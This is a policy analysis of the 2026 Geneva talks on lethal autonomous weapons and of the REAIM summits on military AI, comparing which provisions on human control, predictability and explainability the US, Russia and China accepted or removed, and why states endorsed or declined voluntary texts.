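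According to IANS's summary of a Washington Post report of 26 September, the organisers switched off the UN cameras on Friday and asked civil society observers to leave. US and Russian diplomats then spent much of the day revising the text, with larger teams of lawyers than many other countries had. The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the discussions. The State Department and the Russian foreign ministry did not answer its questions. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) separately names the United States and Russia among the states that weakened the text.

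The table shows the changes side by side. Its middle column is based on the ICRC's description of the July draft and the two accounts of what the group deleted.

| Subject | Drafts before the last day | Adopted text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How the weapon behaves | predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | no such requirement |
| Targets that AI identifies | a human reviews them before an attack | no such requirement |
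| Ethics | a reference to ethical considerations | no reference |
| Stages covered | design and development as well as use | no references to design and development |
| Governing law | international law | IHL only |
| Human role | judgment and control needed to comply with the law | still there |

Some of the weakening came earlier and had other causes. A December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS included a paragraph under which states were to refrain from manufacturing, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that could not comply with IHL. In den Bosch removed it on 3 September because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language and "should" might have diluted existing duties. He had also proposed dropping a limit on the number of attacks a weapon could make by itself. Italy and South Korea welcomed the limit's removal, while Ireland and the ICRC wanted it restored.

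Some states also had a respectable argument against the language on predictability. The United Kingdom said on 2 September that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" were common technical terms but had no distinct legal meaning. The United Arab Emirates had asked what standard they set. Australia, France and Singapore suggested adding "adequately" or "sufficiently". But Ukraine, a country at war, said that requiring predictable and reliable weapons reflected "ordinary common sense". The United Nations transcript for that day records these statements. The chair kept the paragraph and clarified it.

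A compromise without deletions was therefore available. The deletions are also hard to reconcile with US domestic policy. 凤凰网 notes that several of the deleted provisions resembled ones in the 2023 directive. The text was not binding, and three days earlier the delegation had said that it preferred a list of optional measures. Predictability could have gone on that list, so a US argument that a sensible policy need not be a legal duty would not explain its removal.

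The remaining sentence on human control is also weaker than it looks. Before the text was adopted, Türkiye said that references to "control and human judgment" created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control, according to the UN transcript of the final day. Human Rights Watch still considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations.

### When machines propose targets faster than people can check them

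Critics worry that "appropriate" judgment will shrink to almost nothing in a long war. Mako and Al-Thani, who present the US position sympathetically, point to Israel's use of Lavender, a system that listed people to target in Gaza. They write that the volume overwhelmed the operators, who frequently became "little more than a rubber stamp". Their account of Gaza is second-hand, but the mechanism is plausible, because someone who has a long queue of recommendations to approve and has seen no obvious errors so far has little reason to spend longer on the next one.

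Lavender proposed targets and left the decision to people, so it was not a lethal autonomous weapon in the sense used at the Geneva talks. But it shows that a person's approval can be a formality, which undermines both a flexible standard and any treaty that simply requires a person to approve each strike. Whether the people involved have the time, information and authority to refuse matters more than how many of them there are.

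The US reply relies on the safeguards around the decision: commanders set the rules of engagement, the department tests the system and trains its operators, and someone answers for the result afterwards. US doctrine also differs markedly from the rules reported in Gaza. This answer is reasonable for a short naval engagement, where an operator can concentrate on a few contacts. It is less convincing for a campaign with thousands of machine-generated targets. The US military has itself used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify targets in its war with Iran, according to earlier Washington Post reporting cited by IANS.

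Mako and Al-Thani suggest keeping the flexible standard and adding minimum review procedures, more explainable systems and stricter control for high-risk functions. The United States could adopt all of these without a treaty. But four months after they wrote, it helped remove both explainability and human review of AI-identified targets from the Geneva text.

### Five more years

The United States proposed to the Review Conference a five-year process that would have ended with a non-binding document in about 2031, when the next Review Conference is due. The proposal fits the US legal position, since a group that only explains existing law does not need to produce a treaty. It would also have left the Pentagon's directive, in whatever form it then took, as the main detailed limit on American autonomous weapons.

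The conference instead set a 2028 deadline and left the legal form open, so the United States can still hold out for guidelines.

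## The REAIM summits: who endorsed what

Governments have written three non-binding documents on military AI at the REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summits. The United States endorsed the first two, China endorsed only the first, and neither endorsed the third. In Geneva, the United States now asks for a non-binding document and opposes a treaty.

The Netherlands started the REAIM summits in 2023, with South Korea as co-host. The Dutch government's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2023), a letter to parliament, says ministers did not intend REAIM as an alternative to the CCW talks for negotiating on autonomous weapons. REAIM has a broader subject, covering all military uses of AI, including data analysis, reconnaissance and decision support. Companies, universities and campaigners take part alongside governments.

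The two forums also produce texts differently. At REAIM, the organisers consult other governments on a draft and then invite everyone to endorse the result. A government that dislikes the text can decline to endorse it but cannot stop others from doing so. Endorsement creates no legal duty.

| Summit | Text | States attending | States endorsing | China | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
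| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action, 25 points | 80 | 57 | endorsed | endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action, 20 points | 96 | 61 | did not endorse | endorsed |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action, 21 recommendations | 85 | 45 | did not endorse | did not endorse |

The last endorsement figure comes from the list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) and includes states that endorsed it later. Only 35 states signed on the day, according to the Reuters story *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Dawn, 2026). That story wrongly leaves China out of the 2023 group. The Government of the Netherlands' official list (2023) includes both China and the United States.

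### The Hague and the American declaration

The REAIM (2023) Call to Action was easy to endorse. Governments agreed that humans should remain accountable for decisions, that military personnel should understand the limits of the AI they use, and that states should write national strategies. They also recognised that adopting AI too slowly could leave a military behind and that adopting it before testing it properly could cause inadvertent harm. The text does not contain the word "weapon". The South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* reported complaints from human rights experts and academics that the Call to Action was not binding and did not address AI-guided drones. The Chinese and US endorsements therefore reveal very little about what either country would accept on autonomous weapons.

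The United States launched its own text at the summit, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which is also voluntary. According to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, the declaration says states should use military AI within "a responsible human chain of command and control", weigh its risks and benefits, and minimise unintended bias and accidents. The final version has ten measures, including legal reviews, senior oversight of the most consequential uses, realistic testing, and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Much of the declaration resembles the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but it applies to military AI in general.

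Forty-five countries had joined the US declaration by November 2023, and 54 by the following March, when the State Department held the first meeting of endorsing states, according to Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). China was not among them. At The Hague it had recommended working through the UN, and it does not appear to have published a detailed reply to the declaration. Joining would have meant accepting a framework that the United States had written and was running. The declaration's measures were probably not the main obstacle, since China also asks states to train operators and to keep the ability to suspend a weapon.

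### Seoul asks for more

In Seoul, governments came closer to addressing autonomous weapons, the subject of the Geneva talks. The Blueprint for Action (REAIM, *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, 2024) lists AI-enabled weapons and decision-support systems among the uses that deserve particular attention. It calls for "appropriate human involvement", including measures on "human judgement and control over the use of force". Under the Blueprint, the people who use an AI system should be able to understand, explain and trace its output.

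The United States endorsed all of this under President Biden. Eighteen months later, under President Trump, it refused the term "human control" in Geneva. In September 2026 it helped delete explainability and traceability from the Geneva text, even though that text was no more binding than the Blueprint.

Most of the press attention went to another clause of the Blueprint, which says that humans should keep control of, and stay involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". The clause is only half of one of the Blueprint's 20 points, but Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) made it the headline. The headline also overstates the Blueprint by calling it a ban, since the text is voluntary.

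### Why China stayed out in 2024

China has not explained its refusal. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (2024) records Mao saying, the day after the summit, that China had sent a delegation "upon invitation" and would "remain open and constructive in working with other parties". She did not mention the Blueprint. The state-run Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China’s principles of AI governance at summit* (2024) accused Reuters and other foreign media of having "hyped" the refusal, but also gave no reason for it.

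According to the same article, the head of the delegation, Ma Shengkun, told the summit that the major powers should be prudent, respect other countries' security concerns and prevent an arms race. He also recommended risk assessments, staff training and "graded" management of AI systems. Almost all of this is compatible with the Blueprint, so the objection must be to something else.

The nuclear clause is the obvious explanation for China's refusal, and GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* also connected the two. But on 16 November 2024, two months after Seoul, Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, so China evidently accepted the basic principle.

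The Lima statement, though, covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the Seoul clause also covers the steps before and after it, such as working out whether a radar signal is an incoming missile and transmitting a launch order. A government could want a human to make the decision and still prefer not to promise anything about its early-warning software. The Seoul wording also came from the United States, which had put the same clause in the first version of its Political Declaration in February 2023 and dropped it before other states joined.

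So the Lima statement weakens the nuclear explanation without refuting it. The 2026 summit is stronger evidence against it, because that summit's text has no nuclear clause and China still did not endorse it. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), by two researchers at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, treats the omission as unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals. It cites a 2025 General Assembly resolution on AI and nuclear weapons, which all of them opposed or abstained on. That reluctance is true of them as a group, but the United States, Britain and France had accepted the nuclear clause at Seoul.

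Distrust of the organisers may also have played a part. South Korea is an American ally, as are the Netherlands and Britain, which co-hosted the Seoul summit with Singapore and Kenya. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* places the split in the context of the two powers' competition for dominance in AI. Some of the Blueprint's wording would also have given China reason for suspicion. Its endorsers acknowledged the US Political Declaration and called for such initiatives to be "synergistic and complementary", so China's endorsement would have given some recognition to a declaration it had declined to join. They also supported measures to keep harmful military AI from "irresponsible actors". China might have read that as approval of the US export controls that kept it from buying the most advanced American AI chips, though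 this is a guess.

China endorsed the text at the 2023 summit, which the Dutch and South Koreans had also run, and this weakens the argument that the organisers were to blame. In November 2023 China also signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety at a summit in Britain. Both endorsements count against the view of Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, who told Fox News (2024) that China probably stayed out because it generally opposes signing multilateral agreements.

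There is good evidence from after Seoul that China prefers the UN. The Netherlands and South Korea took military AI to the General Assembly, which adopted resolutions on it in 2024 and 2025. The second resolution set up the UN exchange of June 2026. China's disarmament ambassador spoke there, and the United States did not attend. But China had already recommended the UN in 2023 and still endorsed the Call to Action, so this preference alone cannot explain the change.

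The text did change. In The Hague, China could endorse a list of generalities without giving anything up, whatever it thought of the forum. In Seoul, it would have had to accept a broad nuclear clause and a favorable reference to an American initiative, in a forum it did not much like. Probably none of these was decisive on its own.

### A Coruña without either power

The third summit took place in Spain in February 2026, after a delay of several months. *Pathways to Action* (REAIM 2026), issued there, is more practical than the earlier texts. It says states should carry out legal reviews, keep audit trails, report incidents, name a responsible official, and link each system to the uses they have tested it for. It also says they should consider arrangements for crisis communication in case AI contributes to an unintended escalation. One paragraph warns that AI may advance faster than the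 methods for checking it, and mentions artificial general intelligence and superintelligence.

The wording on the human role had moved towards the American position. The text omits the phrase "human control" and says that the "nature and degree of human involvement should be appropriate" to the context, the function and the system's technical characteristics, among other things. This is very close to the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the United States had endorsed stronger language in Seoul. The contents therefore do not explain the American refusal well.

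The US government does not seem to have given an official reason. The best explanation is the change of administration. The new administration had declined to sign a voluntary declaration that China signed at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and later that year it rejected global governance of AI at the UN. REAIM is outside the UN and has no central authority, so that objection does not strictly apply to it, but the administration appears to dislike international AI declarations more generally.

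Several attendees gave Reuters a different reason why so few countries signed, saying that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. The RSIS researchers mention fears at the time that the United States would annex Greenland. This is better evidence of why some American allies didn't sign than of why the United States didn't, since an ally might have declined to avoid annoying Washington.

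The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits on military AI but feared limiting themselves more than their adversaries did. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides go ahead because each does better that way whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both held back. Brekelmans said Russia and China were moving fast, and thought this also made work on responsible use more urgent.

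His description fits a ban on a useful weapon, but it fits the Pathways much less well. The dilemma arises only if restraint puts a state at a disadvantage, and a military mostly benefits from testing its systems and training their operators, whatever its rivals do. Sharing information about oversight could put a state at a disadvantage, but states promised to share it only "where consistent with national security". The United States also faced the same rivals in 2024, when it endorsed the Blueprint.

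The dilemma may explain some of the other absences. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all NATO members bordering Russia, endorsed the 2023 text but are missing from the Spanish list. They have reason to fear both falling behind Russia and offending the United States. But Finland and Norway, which also border Russia, are on the list. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process, told Reuters that some countries were uncomfortable with more concrete policies. This discomfort probably contributed, although endorsements rose between The Hague and Seoul while the text became more demanding.

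China's possible motives are the same as in 2024, except that the nuclear clause is no longer one of them. China could still object to the forum or to the more detailed recommendations on national practice. The summit ended without an announcement of a fourth.

### Voluntary rules compared with binding ones

The United States has preferred voluntary rules but has not accepted every set offered. The Biden administration accepted two sets and wrote a third. The Trump administration refused the next set, at A Coruña, then nine months later asked the CCW for a non-binding document on autonomous weapons. These choices are consistent if it wants a voluntary text that it can veto. At the CCW in Geneva, it could hold up the whole text until others removed what it disliked, while at A Coruña it could only accept or reject the finished text.

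China calls for a ban but has turned down two weaker REAIM texts. This looks like bad faith only if the REAIM texts are steps towards a ban, which is not obvious. Strong supporters of a treaty have also been unenthusiastic about them. Of the seven countries that proposed a timetable for treaty negotiations in October 2026, only Belgium is on the 2023 list. Belgium, Austria, Ireland and Panama endorsed the 2026 text, but Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand did not. In Geneva, where China and the United States each had a veto, China has gone along with steps weaker than a ban, including the guiding principles of 2019 and the text of September 2026.

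Voluntary texts do have advantages. States can finish them quickly, without ratification and without a government that would have blocked a treaty, and can start with little and add more later. Giacomo Persi Paoli, also of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, defended this approach to Reuters in Seoul, saying that "by going too fast, too soon," organisers risked losing many countries (Lee, *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*).

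But a government can abandon a voluntary text without telling anyone. The United States did not have to withdraw from the Blueprint before it opposed similar language in Geneva. To leave a CCW protocol, a country must give a year's notice, and if it is at war when the year ends, it remains bound until the war is over. However, the United States has given no sign that it would join a protocol on autonomous weapons. China might, if the protocol banned only the weapons on China's own list.
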